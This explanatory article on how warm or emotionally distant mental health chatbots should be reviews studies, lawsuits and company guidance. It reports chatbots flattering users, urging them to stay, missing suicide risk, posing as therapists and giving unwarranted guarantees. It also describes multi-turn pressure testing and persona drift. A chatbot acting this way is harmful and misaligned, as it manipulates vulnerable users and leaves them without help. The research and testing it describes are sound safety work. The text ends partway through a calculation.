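The most effective of the five tactics makes people curious. It expresses no affection, and a chatbot could use it in a completely flat tone. The neediest reply kept people in the conversation for the shortest time. Removing emotional language would therefore have eliminated the weakest tactic and kept the strongest.

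Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt explained none. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one person who replied to the chatbot's pleas with "You take care of yourself too". The delays were under two minutes on average, but these people had no history with the chatbot. Someone who has confided in it for months may find it harder to leave.

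### Why tests of single replies miss violations

Developers often test a chatbot by sending it one alarming message and checking the reply. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three small mental health chatbots this way, and the chatbots offered suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, all three failed to respond properly when the user revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly.

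In one example, the user first says that nothing seems to matter. By the fifth turn they think everyone would be better off without them, and by the twelfth they see no point in continuing. The chatbot sympathises each time, ending with "That exhaustion is valid." Each reply might seem kind on its own, but together the replies leave a person in growing danger without help or another perspective.

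In *When Support Crosses the Line*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on a larger scale. They wrote 1,058 scenarios in Chinese, based on China's laws and professional codes for mental health care. A simulated user pressured the chatbot for up to 15 turns, for example by calling it the only one they could trust or by presenting a request as fiction.

| Model | Violation in the first reply | Violation within 15 replies |
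|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| SoulChat (built for counselling) | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| ChatCounselor (built for counselling) | 66.7% | 94.1% |

A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed about three quarters of the scenarios that GPT-5.5 eventually failed. ChatCounselor and SoulChat, both trained for counselling, did worst and third worst of the nine models, so that training gave no protection, though both models date from 2023.

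Before each message, a search program tried different kinds of pressure and favoured those most likely to cause a violation, so these figures don't estimate how often violations happen in ordinary use. The totals would rise even if the models didn't get worse as the conversation went on, because each reply is another chance to fail. In the scenarios where GPT-5.5's first reply was acceptable, 25.4% failed over the next 14 replies. A constant risk of about 2% per reply would produce the same total (1 − 0.979¹⁴ ≈ 0.26), compared with a 7.5% risk in the first reply. The risk fell partly because the hardest scenarios had already failed on the first reply.

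Cheng, Kang and colleagues found even higher rates. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients who each talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a script, 87.3% of conversations ended in a violation, on average at turn 9.2. When the patients adapted to the chatbot's replies, the rate was about the same (88%), but the violation came at turn 4.6 on average. The most difficult requests came late in the script, so the later violations in scripted conversations may reflect the timing of those requests rather than a gradual loss of restraint.

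### Persona drift

Lu and colleagues looked for gradual change inside the model. Developers train a language model to play one character, the helpful assistant, but it can play many others. "Persona drift" means it slips out of the assistant's character during a conversation without being asked to.

To measure this, the researchers had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the internal numbers described earlier. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average when the model answered as itself. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how closely the model resembles its usual character.

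They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The models stayed close to the assistant's character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability were among those that caused the most drift.

Drift matters because a model that has left its usual character is more likely to do harm. When the researchers had a model play a role and then asked it for something dangerous, its position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it complied.

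However, the slope seems less slippery than the one Gutheil and Gabbard described. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but it poorly predicted how far the model would move from its previous one. Practical requests tend to bring the model back into character, but a distressed user is unlikely to make many of them, so the model may remain out of character for much of the conversation.

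### Does keeping the model in character reduce harm?

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift with a method called activation capping. At each step, the program checks the model's position on the axis. If it is above a set threshold, nothing changes. If it is below, the program moves it back:

new activations = original activations + (threshold − position) × Assistant Axis

Here the axis has a length of one, so the model ends up exactly at the threshold. The researchers did this in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

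Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. But that reduction was measured on 1,100 prompts in which someone told the model to play a harmful character, so it doesn't show what happens when a distressed person confides in a chatbot.

The evidence for emotional conversations consists of a few examples. The researchers replayed the conversations in which Llama and Qwen had claimed a special bond, with the same user messages but with capping. Qwen now suggested contact with other people instead of encouraging the user to withdraw from everyone else. Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but now treated it as a sign of serious distress. These results are encouraging, but the users were simulated, and real people would have responded differently to the new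 replies.

Capping differs from emotional distance, since the capped Qwen still offered emotional support. When the researchers pushed models that had not yet been trained as assistants towards the same end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, and as friendly or kind. This suggests that a model can stay in a limited role without becoming cold.

### What the lawsuits allege

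Lawsuits against chatbot companies complain about both emotional closeness and crisis handling. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbots had posed as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on the allegations. An emotionally distant design would have prevented a chatbot from posing as a lover, but it might still have let one claim to be a psychotherapist.

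The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The first allegation describes a failure of crisis handling, while the second is closer to the exclusive bond that advocates of distance fear. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In December 2025, CBS News reported a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a man's paranoid delusions before a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

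Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

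None of these failures is mainly about closeness. Encouraging delusions is a form of collusion, and a neutral chatbot can do it too. The other failures concern competence and crisis handling. An affectionate manner might have made users more likely to trust bad replies, but the states would object in much the same way if a chatbot gave those replies coldly.

### Which violations distance removes

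How much distance can achieve depends on which of the nine design choices it covers.

| Violation | Does distance remove it? |
|---|---|
| Claiming love, pain or consciousness | Yes, by definition |
| Taking a romantic role | Yes, by definition |
| Promising to be there forever | Yes, if the design also rules out promises made in plain language |
| Discouraging the user from leaving | Only if designers change how the chatbot handles goodbyes |
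| Guaranteeing that nothing bad will happen | No |
| Claiming to be a licensed therapist | No, and a detached tone might make the claim more believable |
| Promising secrecy or mishandling private information | No |
| Missing signs of suicide risk | No |

In each of three studies, about one in eight violations depended on closeness: 2 of the 15 risks in the Brown study, 9 of the 67 failures that Chandra and colleagues found, and 12.1% of the violations recorded by Cheng, Kang and colleagues. The agreement is partly luck, since the three teams counted different things and each chose what to look for. They also didn't weight the violations by severity, and a false romance can do more damage than several small lapses.

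False certainty, such as "You will definitely be fine", was the most common violation in the study by Cheng, Kang and colleagues, making up about half of the total. Such a guarantee can do harm even when it is given without warmth, as can the reassurance that people with OCD seek.

A warm chatbot can still be honest about its limits. Branch and Covaci instructed one version of GPT-5.2 to be warm and another to be neutral, then gave both a message from a confused person who thought the chatbot sounded like their daughter and asked it to come and sit with them. Both replied that they were not the daughter and could not come. The warm version also offered to "stay here" while the person called someone. Branch and Covaci worry that a person with dementia might remember the comfort and forget the correction, so they favour the neutral version for such users.

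## When does distance become invalidation?

Distance becomes invalidation when a chatbot withholds recognition as well as affection. Someone who writes "I haven't slept since the funeral" doesn't need the chatbot to say it is heartbroken, but if the reply goes straight to sleep tips, they may conclude that it ignored the funeral. In experiments with human helpers, dismissive replies have had clearer effects than sympathetic ones, so a plain manner may do little harm as long as the chatbot isn't dismissive.

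### Validating a feeling without endorsing a belief

The psychologist Marsha Linehan made validation central to dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for suicidal behaviour and for borderline personality disorder, which involves intense, unstable emotions and relationships. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) explain in *The who and what of validation* that the therapy balances validation with pressure to change.

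Linehan distinguished six levels of validation. The table is based on a summary by Palo Alto University, with invented replies to a woman whose sister has ignored her calls for a week. She is convinced that her sister hates her, and she is about to send a furious message.

| Level | What the helper does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays attention | "What happened when you rang on Sunday?" |
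| 2 | Reflects accurately what the person said | "You've called four times, and the silence hurts." |
| 3 | Guesses at what the person hasn't said, and is willing to be wrong | "Are you afraid she's cutting you off for good?" |
| 4 | Relates the reaction to the person's history or biology | "Your father once stopped speaking to you for a year. No wonder this alarms you." |
| 5 | Treats the reaction as normal | "Most people would be upset by a week of this." |
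| 6 | Is genuine, and treats the person as an equal who can cope | "That's a rotten week. I'd hold off on the message, though." |

None of these replies agrees that the sister hates her, and the last one argues against her plan.

A warm response can also be invalidating. Erikson (2011), in *Evaluating the Effect of Interpersonal Responding on Emotional Sensitivity and Reactivity*, counts "fragilizing" as a form of invalidation. The helper supports a harmful habit, often warmly and with good intentions, as if the person could manage nothing better. For example, a helper might say, "You poor thing, of course you can't take the train." Refusing to support the habit can be more validating.

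### What dismissive replies do to people

In an influential experiment, Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti gave 70 students stressful mental arithmetic and randomly assigned them to hear validating or invalidating feedback about how they felt. They measured the students' heart rate, their reported emotions, and their skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

According to Kuo and colleagues, the invalidated students' negative feelings, heart rate and skin conductance all rose over the session. The validated students' heart rate fell, their skin conductance rose less steeply, and their negative feelings did not change significantly. Erikson, whose dissertation Fruzzetti supervised, says instead that validation reduced students' self-reported emotion. In both accounts, the invalidated students ended up more agitated than the validated ones.

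A study that compares only a validated group with an invalidated one can't show whether validation soothed people or invalidation upset them. *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, by Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, added a third group. Ninety healthy volunteers, mostly students in their early twenties, did three rounds of arithmetic that nobody could finish in time. After each round, two groups described their feelings to an experimenter, who answered for about two minutes with prepared statements. One group heard validating statements, such as "lots of people have said that they felt that way", and the other heard invalidating ones, such as "nobody else has said that they felt that way". The third group typed their feelings into an online form and got no reply.

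| | Validated | Invalidated | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt the experimenter understood and accepted their responses (1 to 5) | 4.75 | 2.26 | 4.18 |
| Felt safe during the task (1 to 4) | 3.83 | 3.27 | 3.77 |
| Would not take part again (people, out of about 30) | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Volunteers who received invalidating replies felt less safe than those who received validating replies or none, and had increasingly higher heart rates as the tasks went on. Validated volunteers did no better than those who got no reply. Greville-Harris and colleagues conclude that helpers may achieve more by avoiding invalidation than by adding validation.

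That conclusion would favour a plain chatbot, and it fits the Japanese trial, in which the character that said "Uh-huh" left people no more depressed than the sympathetic one. But groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit from validation. On negative mood, the group that received no reply fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. Unlike people filling in a form, people who confide in a chatbot expect an answer, and a reply that ignores what they said may feel more like a snub than like silence. The researchers also excluded anyone with a history of psychological disorder.

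Psychologists at Ohio State University had 307 students describe a real event that had made them angry, such as a theft or a partner's infidelity. Experimenters validated some students' anger with lines like "Of course you'd be angry about that" and invalidated others' with lines like "That doesn't sound like anger." Telling the story lowered the students' mood. According to Guideposts' *I understand why you feel that way*, mood soon recovered in the students whose anger was validated, but not in the others.

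Kuo and colleagues tested validation from a computer instead of a human helper. In their study, 126 students listened to a recording that asked them to imagine a rejection, such as a mother's disappointment over exam marks, and then rated their emotions. The computer named each student's strongest emotion and stated that either 90% or only 10% of other people had reported something similar. Students who generally had more trouble managing their emotions benefited more when the computer validated sadness or shame, but less when it validated fear. The researchers did not correct for making several comparisons, so this pattern needs replication. If it holds, the same reassuring sentence could help an ashamed user more than a frightened one.

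People with more severe difficulties may need more than validation. Erikson randomly assigned 130 people to validating or invalidating feedback during stressful arithmetic. Those with more features of borderline personality disorder reacted more strongly in both groups.

### Five ways a distant chatbot can dismiss someone

Researchers have rarely compared chatbot refusals or crisis messages in people who were actually in distress, so the risks below are mostly inferences from the experiments on human helpers.

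The most familiar case is a reply that contains only a hotline number. Suppose a user writes, "I don't want to be here any more, and I've never told anyone that." The reply should include a crisis number, but if it contains nothing else, it fails to acknowledge what the person said or how hard it was to say. The same reply could have gone to anyone who typed a certain keyword. One of the peer counsellors in the Brown study made a similar complaint about the replies to suicidal thoughts.

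Outright refusal is worse, because the person learns only that the subject is unwelcome. Lecturing resembles the "insisting" feedback in the arithmetic experiment, where volunteers heard that they shouldn't be so stressed. Techzine quotes OpenAI's promise to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", so the company considered both to be faults in its products. But its statement covers every kind of request and doesn't show how often people in distress are refused or lectured.

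A sudden change of tone may hurt even when each sentence is reasonable on its own. If a chatbot has joked with someone for half an hour and turns formal as soon as they mention self-harm, the formality can feel like a punishment for being honest. In the arithmetic experiment, eight of the ten people who would not come back were from the invalidated group. A user who feels punished for being honest may hide the next bad night, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can respond to it.

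Repeated reminders that the chatbot feels nothing are harder to judge. A single reminder is honest, some laws require such reminders, and the American adolescents who read the "transparent" conversation still rated that chatbot as fairly helpful. But a fifth reminder in one evening gives the user no new information, and if it comes just after the user says "you're the only one I've told", it also addresses something they didn't ask about.

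Reassurance can also feel invalidating. Greville-Harris and colleagues cite research in which doctors told patients with unexplained symptoms that nothing was wrong. Some patients felt the doctor hadn't taken them seriously, and some described their symptoms at greater length to make the doctor listen. A chatbot that writes "Everyone feels like this sometimes" to a person with severe depression may well have the same effect.

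### A neutral answer to the wrong question

A chatbot can also invalidate people by missing what they mean. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford University gave chatbots prompts that hinted at suicidal thoughts. Quartz reports that the chatbots responded appropriately only about 80% of the time. In one prompt, the user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, and the chatbot listed some.

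That reply was dangerous, even though it was factual and calm and contained none of the intimacy that advocates of distance worry about. Moore and colleagues also found that models expressed stigma, and more of it towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. A model can express such prejudice in a neutral tone.

Newer models seem to notice danger more often. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested three OpenAI models with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic and self-harm. Another language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average score for recognising and responding to a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini's never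 dropped below 7.8.

The newer model's score for avoiding harmful advice and staying within its role was 9.28 overall, down from 9.70, and 7.64 in the conversation about panic attacks, down from 9.68. The scoring penalised advice that should come from a professional, so some of the decline may reflect a greater willingness to help.

These results don't settle how today's models behave. GPT-5-mini was a smaller version of GPT-5, newer models have since replaced it, and scripted users can't react to a reply that misses the point.

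### How GPT-4o became too agreeable, and then disappeared

The largest real-world case began with a chatbot that was too agreeable. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update led the model to flatter users and please them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". In Linehan's terms, this was not validation, because the model was endorsing beliefs and plans, not just recognising the feelings behind them.

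OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's launch checks did not test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released the update. The company began withdrawing it three days later and called the release the wrong decision.

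In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many found the new model cold. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14. One person wrote of their chatbot, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Another had named theirs Rui and said that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and wanted the earlier model back.

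OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. It later said that some paying users had wanted more time to adapt and preferred the old model's "conversational style and warmth". It also said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day by then. Some of them objected to GPT-5.2's added safeguards, which were partly meant to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

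### What people had lost

Grief was only part of the protest. About 27% of the posts in Lai's sample expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical uses. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar pattern on a large Reddit forum. In the week after GPT-5's release, 1,332 posts, or 27.2% of the total, complained about the new model, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Around 400 of those, or 30%, involved therapy, companionship or another emotional tie. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 14.9% of a later collection of about 57,000 posts as accounts of experiences with GPT-4o. These experiences included creative and practical help as well as companionship.

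Many people were angry about how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to include demands for rights or a say in the decision (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but they were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. About half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" included such demands.

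The episode is poor evidence about the effect of a cooler tone alone, because GPT-4o's users lost a familiar style, a working tool and the ability to choose in the same week, and some also lost conversations. If OpenAI had replaced a cool model with a warm one just as abruptly, some of the same people might have protested.

The reaction is better evidence that removing closeness differs from never offering it. Users of the companion app Replika reacted similarly in 2023, when its maker removed erotic role-play and some described the change as their companion's death. Lai suggests archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Each would give people time to adjust, though continued access could also prolong dependence.

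### Why protest doesn't measure harm

The posts can't show whether anybody's mental health got worse, because nobody measured the posters' symptoms before or after the change. Lai's sample came from 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign hashtag are trying to persuade a company, so they have a reason to use strong language. People who were relieved to lose GPT-4o, or who were harmed by losing it and told no one, would be missing from the data.

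Protest mainly shows what people wanted. The users who tried the April update also liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it because of the risks to them. A person might write the same post about missing a chatbot whether it helped them through depression or encouraged a delusion.

Keeman and Keeman tested the protesters' central complaint, that newer models had lost their empathy. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers argue that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy.

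The users could still be right. Keeman and Keeman told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden the difference users complained about. The scores were also so close to the maximum that one model had little room to stand out. The test did not include full GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The empathy score covered recognising and validating feelings, so two models could score equally even if one used a much drier style. The result is still useful to designers because it suggests a model can become more alert to danger without becoming worse at recognising what people feel.

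### Does formulaic sympathy validate anyone?

Language models rarely leave out sympathetic phrases. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), three models and a group of people with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Readers rated the models' replies as more empathic on average (4.14 to 4.20) than the human ones (3.71).

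Quartz attributes a similar result from 2023 largely to length, since ChatGPT's answers to medical questions had a median of 211 words and the doctors' answers had a median of 52. Length can't explain the newer result, because GPT-4 Turbo's replies were as long as the human ones and the other two models' replies were shorter.

The researchers then labelled each part of a reply by its function. Between 83% and 90% of the models' replies, and 40% of the human ones, opened by restating the problem and calling the feeling understandable, then alternated between advice or information and more encouragement. In a second study with 1,000 posts, 60% to 83% of replies from newer versions of the models followed this pattern, but only 6% of popular replies by Reddit users did.

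Stock phrases can still make someone feel understood. The experimenters who validated volunteers after the arithmetic also chose their replies from a short list, and those volunteers rated them 4.75 out of 5 for understanding. But the phrases had no clear benefit over no reply. In human therapy, too, the number of empathic reflections was almost unrelated to recovery.

The template mostly covers two of Linehan's levels, reflecting what the person said and treating the feeling as normal. It seldom includes a question. In the first study, between 1% and 11% of the models' replies included one. Without questions, a chatbot can't check a guess about what the person left unsaid, and it learns little of the history that would explain why the event hurt so much. "It's understandable that you feel hurt" would suit almost anyone, including the woman whose sister won't answer.

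Readers in these studies judged single replies to other people's problems. Someone who uses the same app every night would see the pattern repeat, and replies that sounded attentive at first might start to sound automatic. That may be one reason people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt less understood as the month went on, though the trial didn't test this. So generic warmth probably protects people from feeling dismissed at first, but a specific question in plain language may help them more later.

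### Which parts of distance carry the risk

Refusing to name the user's feeling is the most likely of the nine design choices to invalidate, because validation depends on recognizing that feeling. Ending a conversation is also risky if the chatbot suggests a pause just after the user discloses something painful.

A chatbot can safely dispute a person's belief or plan, but disputing their feelings is unsafe. "I don't think her silence proves she hates you" questions the person's interpretation without denying their hurt, while "There's no reason to be upset" dismisses the hurt itself. Starting each conversation without memory of earlier ones carries a smaller risk. People have to retell painful events, and the chatbot can't relate a reaction to their past, but memory made little difference to how people rated the chatbot in the British trial.

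An even tone seems mostly harmless, although the coldest setting in that trial left some people feeling worse about the chatbot when they said goodbye. There is no good evidence that people feel dismissed because a chatbot has never claimed to love them, invented a past, promised to be there forever or messaged them first. The danger comes when a company offers those things for a year and then removes them overnight.

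## How can a designer set the right amount of warmth?

No study has found an ideal amount of warmth for a mental health chatbot. Instead of looking for one setting on a scale from cold to warm, designers can decide separately how friendly the chatbot sounds, what feelings it claims to have, what it promises and when it disagrees with users. A friendly tone seems mostly harmless as long as the chatbot still contradicts users when it should, but there is little evidence that professing affection helps anyone. Professional and company guidance is mostly consistent with this, although few researchers have tested whether following it helps users.

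### What the guidance asks for

The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) covers both general assistants and wellbeing apps. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out rules and defaults for the models behind ChatGPT. A post by an OpenAI employee, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, explains the company's approach to warmth. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the constitution's rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

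| | American Psychological Association | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Fewer human-like features, and no shows of empathy designed to increase use | Warm by default, without seeking an emotional bond | Empathic |
| Claimed feelings or identity | No false impression of emotional capacity | No suggestion of an inner life | Honest about being an AI |
| Disagreement | Less sycophancy, and no support for delusions | Care with false or unsupported premises | Less sycophancy |
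| Other people | Crisis contacts, and no steering users away from real-life conversations | No encouragement of reliance that could replace real-world support | Safeguards for conversations about suicide and self-harm |
| Evidence cited | Published research | Internal tests and clinicians' reviews | Its own tests of Claude |

The association and the two companies differ most on tone. The association lists warm, personalised replies and flattery among the features that can strengthen unhealthy bonds, while both companies want some warmth or empathy. Earlier experiments partly support both sides, since a friendly tone didn't distort people's judgement but did make them sadder to stop using the chatbot.

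The guidance on claimed feelings has better support. In the four-week British trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI seemed conscious and whether it really was conscious or had feelings. People who used warm versions, which simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experience, scored 11 points higher out of 100 on the first question than people who used cold ones, and about 5 points higher on the second. A single session did not significantly change answers to the second question. Most people still thought AI wasn't conscious, but a month with a chatbot that talks about its feelings seems to make some users more inclined to believe it has them.

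The association cites a single reference for its advice on breaks, memory and human-like features. It also acknowledges a lack of large, high-quality trials, even for apps designed for mental health.

The companies mostly rely on tests of what their models write. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT avoids replies that might reinforce "emotional reliance", which it defines as signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic described similar tests for sycophancy and for conversations about suicide and self-harm. These tests can catch bad replies but can't show whether people who read better replies become less dependent.

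Statistics from real conversations can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons, as when it refused to give dangerous weight-loss advice. The rate may be low because few users asked for anything harmful, but Claude may also have gone along with less obvious problems, such as repeated requests for reassurance.

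### One message, three replies

Suppose a user writes, "Everyone hates me. You're the only one who understands." The three replies below are invented examples.

A cold reply might be:

> "I am an AI and cannot understand you. It is unlikely that everyone hates you. Please contact a mental health professional."

An effusive reply might be:

> "Oh, that breaks my heart! They don't deserve you. I understand you better than anyone, and I'll always be here. Stay and tell me everything."

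A calibrated reply might be:

> "That sounds painfully lonely. I'm not sure everyone hates you, but something has made it feel that way. What happened today? I'm an AI and only know what you've typed, so it might help to tell someone who knows you, too. Is there anyone you'd normally ring?"

| Design choice | Cold | Effusive | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Formal | Gushing | Plain and friendly |
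| Naming the user's feeling | Doesn't | Doesn't | "Painfully lonely" |
| Claiming feelings of its own | Makes no claim | "That breaks my heart" | Makes no claim |
| Promises of presence | None | "I'll always be here" | None |
| Agreement | Contradicts the user at once | Blames the other people | Doubts "everyone" and asks what happened |
| Ending the conversation | Refers the user elsewhere and stops | Urges the user to stay | Asks about other people without ending the conversation |

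The effusive reply is emotional but never names the user's feeling. It starts with the chatbot's supposed heartbreak, then takes the user's side against people the chatbot knows nothing about. Without the exclamation mark and the heartbreak, it would sound more restrained, but the claim to understand the user "better than anyone" would still encourage them to give up on other people.

In the calibrated reply, the chatbot asks what happened because the user could be nearly right. If a girl's whole class has been posting insults about her, "It is unlikely that everyone hates you" is dismissive and may be wrong about the people she sees every day. If the user thinks strangers are plotting against them, their answer may reveal that, and the chatbot will need to respond differently.

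If the user says there is nobody to ring, asking again would only remind them that they are alone, so the chatbot could suggest something easier, such as a helpline or a local group. It also shouldn't wait for the user to mention suicide before asking about it. If the user says people would be better off without them, the chatbot should ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves, give crisis contacts and keep talking.

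### Controls inside the model

The simplest way to get replies like the third one is a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation and that the model processes with the user's messages each time it replies. The developer might instruct the model to name the user's feeling, claim no feelings of its own and ask about other people without pressing. These instructions are quick to write and to remove.

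But a prompt gives only rough control over warmth. Kirk and colleagues wrote instructions for several levels of relationship-seeking and scored the replies on a ten-point scale. An increase equivalent to one unit of steering raised GPT-4o's score by 0.78 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83, compared with 2.39 for steering itself. The same instructions can produce different amounts of warmth in different models, so a company that changes models needs to retest its prompt.

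Prompts also may not change what happens to users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the "neutral" voice in the MIT and OpenAI trial came from a system prompt that made it "more emotionally-distant and professional" than ChatGPT's usual voice. The trial found no significant effect on dependence.

A user may also ask the model to ignore the prompt. To settle such conflicts, OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override "root" rules, and only OpenAI can change "system" rules. Developers' instructions come next, followed by users' instructions and then "guidelines", which context can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing.

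A mental health app's rule against professing love should therefore be a developer instruction, which should hold even if the user begs the chatbot to say it loves them. If the rule were only a guideline, a week of flirting could provide enough context to override it. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the new manner persists without a prompt. But it is harder to undo and, as the earlier experiments showed, can make a model less accurate or honest. The developer therefore has to repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

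Steering changes the activations while the model writes. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 candidate vectors at different layers of two models, then chose one that changed warmth strongly without making the text incoherent. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the model's results on most of 12 standard tests stayed within 2% to 5% of normal, but they got worse beyond that range.

A control labelled "warmth" can also change other traits. The steered model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5, the coldest setting, to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The coldest setting was the least sycophantic, which is some evidence for emotional distance, but it still left a good deal of sycophancy. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which an app maker that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually doesn't have.

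### Controls in the rest of the product

Some apps respect people's preferences by letting them choose the chatbot's personality, but most users never change the tone settings, so the default still matters most. Users may also choose the personality they enjoy on the first evening, when warm chatbots have their greatest advantage. A designer could let users change the tone while keeping the rules on claimed feelings, promises and disagreement fixed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly separates hard rules from defaults that people can change.

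Users can also limit their own use. According to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), the APA advises patients to cap their use so that it doesn't take time from sleep, work or social contact. A user who has come to rely on the chatbot may find it hard to keep to a cap alone. Many therapists could help set one, since more than three quarters of the psychologists the APA surveyed had patients who had discussed using AI for mental health.

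The American Psychological Association recommends limiting a chatbot's memory to prevent "the illusion of a continuous relationship". Memory usually works by adding text to the prompt. In the British trial, another model summarised each conversation, and the chatbot received the summaries the next time. This barely affected attachment, and it increased how much participants saw the chatbot as a friend by only 3 points out of 100.

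Limiting memory also has drawbacks. If a chatbot keeps no record of a user's suicidal thoughts from last week, it may miss the significance of tonight's message. It might be better for the app to store goals and safety information but not running jokes, and to let users see and delete what it has stored. The designer should set any limit at the start, before users become attached. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), nearly everyone with an emotional bond to an AI reported strong distress at the idea of losing access to it or their shared memories.

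The app sends the notifications, so even a chatbot with a restrained manner can interrupt someone five times a day. Turning them all off might stop a patient from practising an exercise, so a designer could keep reminders the user has scheduled and drop those triggered by the user's absence, such as "You've been quiet since Thursday."

A planned ending gives the user a date and something to do afterwards. An app might offer eight weekly sessions, mention the last one from the sixth onwards, and use that last session to write a plan for bad days. This won't prevent all sadness. Participants in the British trial knew when it would end, but their separation distress still rose most in the final week.

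Companion apps probably need to prepare users more carefully for changes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts after Replika removed erotic role-play and after OpenAI switched to GPT-5. Replika users expressed more sadness and were more likely to say the companion they knew was completely lost. In another study, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other app, brand, game character or car, but less than a pet. These were predictions, though, and may have been wrong.

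Handing a user over to a human takes several steps, and each can fail. The software has to detect the danger, the app has to offer a person or service, someone has to be available, and the user has to accept. The association asks for clear contact details and clickable links, but a link does not help if nobody answers at 3 a.m. It also recommends that people regularly review a representative sample of conversations, which could catch cases the software did not flag.

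### The trade-off for 1,000 users

The British and Japanese trials give some idea of what a designer might gain and lose. The number needed to harm in the British trial was 23, so for 1,000 users:

1,000 ÷ 23 ≈ 43

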